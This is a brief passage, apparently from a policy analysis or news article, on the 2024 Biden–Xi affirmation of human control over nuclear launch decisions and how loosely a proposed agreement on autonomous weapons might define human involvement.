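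In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written summary of their meeting. The commitment doesn't cover conventional weapons and includes no way to check whether either side complies.

Even the agreement that Bessent described might not restrict autonomous weapons much. A commander who launches a radar-homing munition into a chosen area is involved in a military decision, although nobody approves the particular radar it destroys. If that involvement is enough, the agreement would permit all three test weapons.
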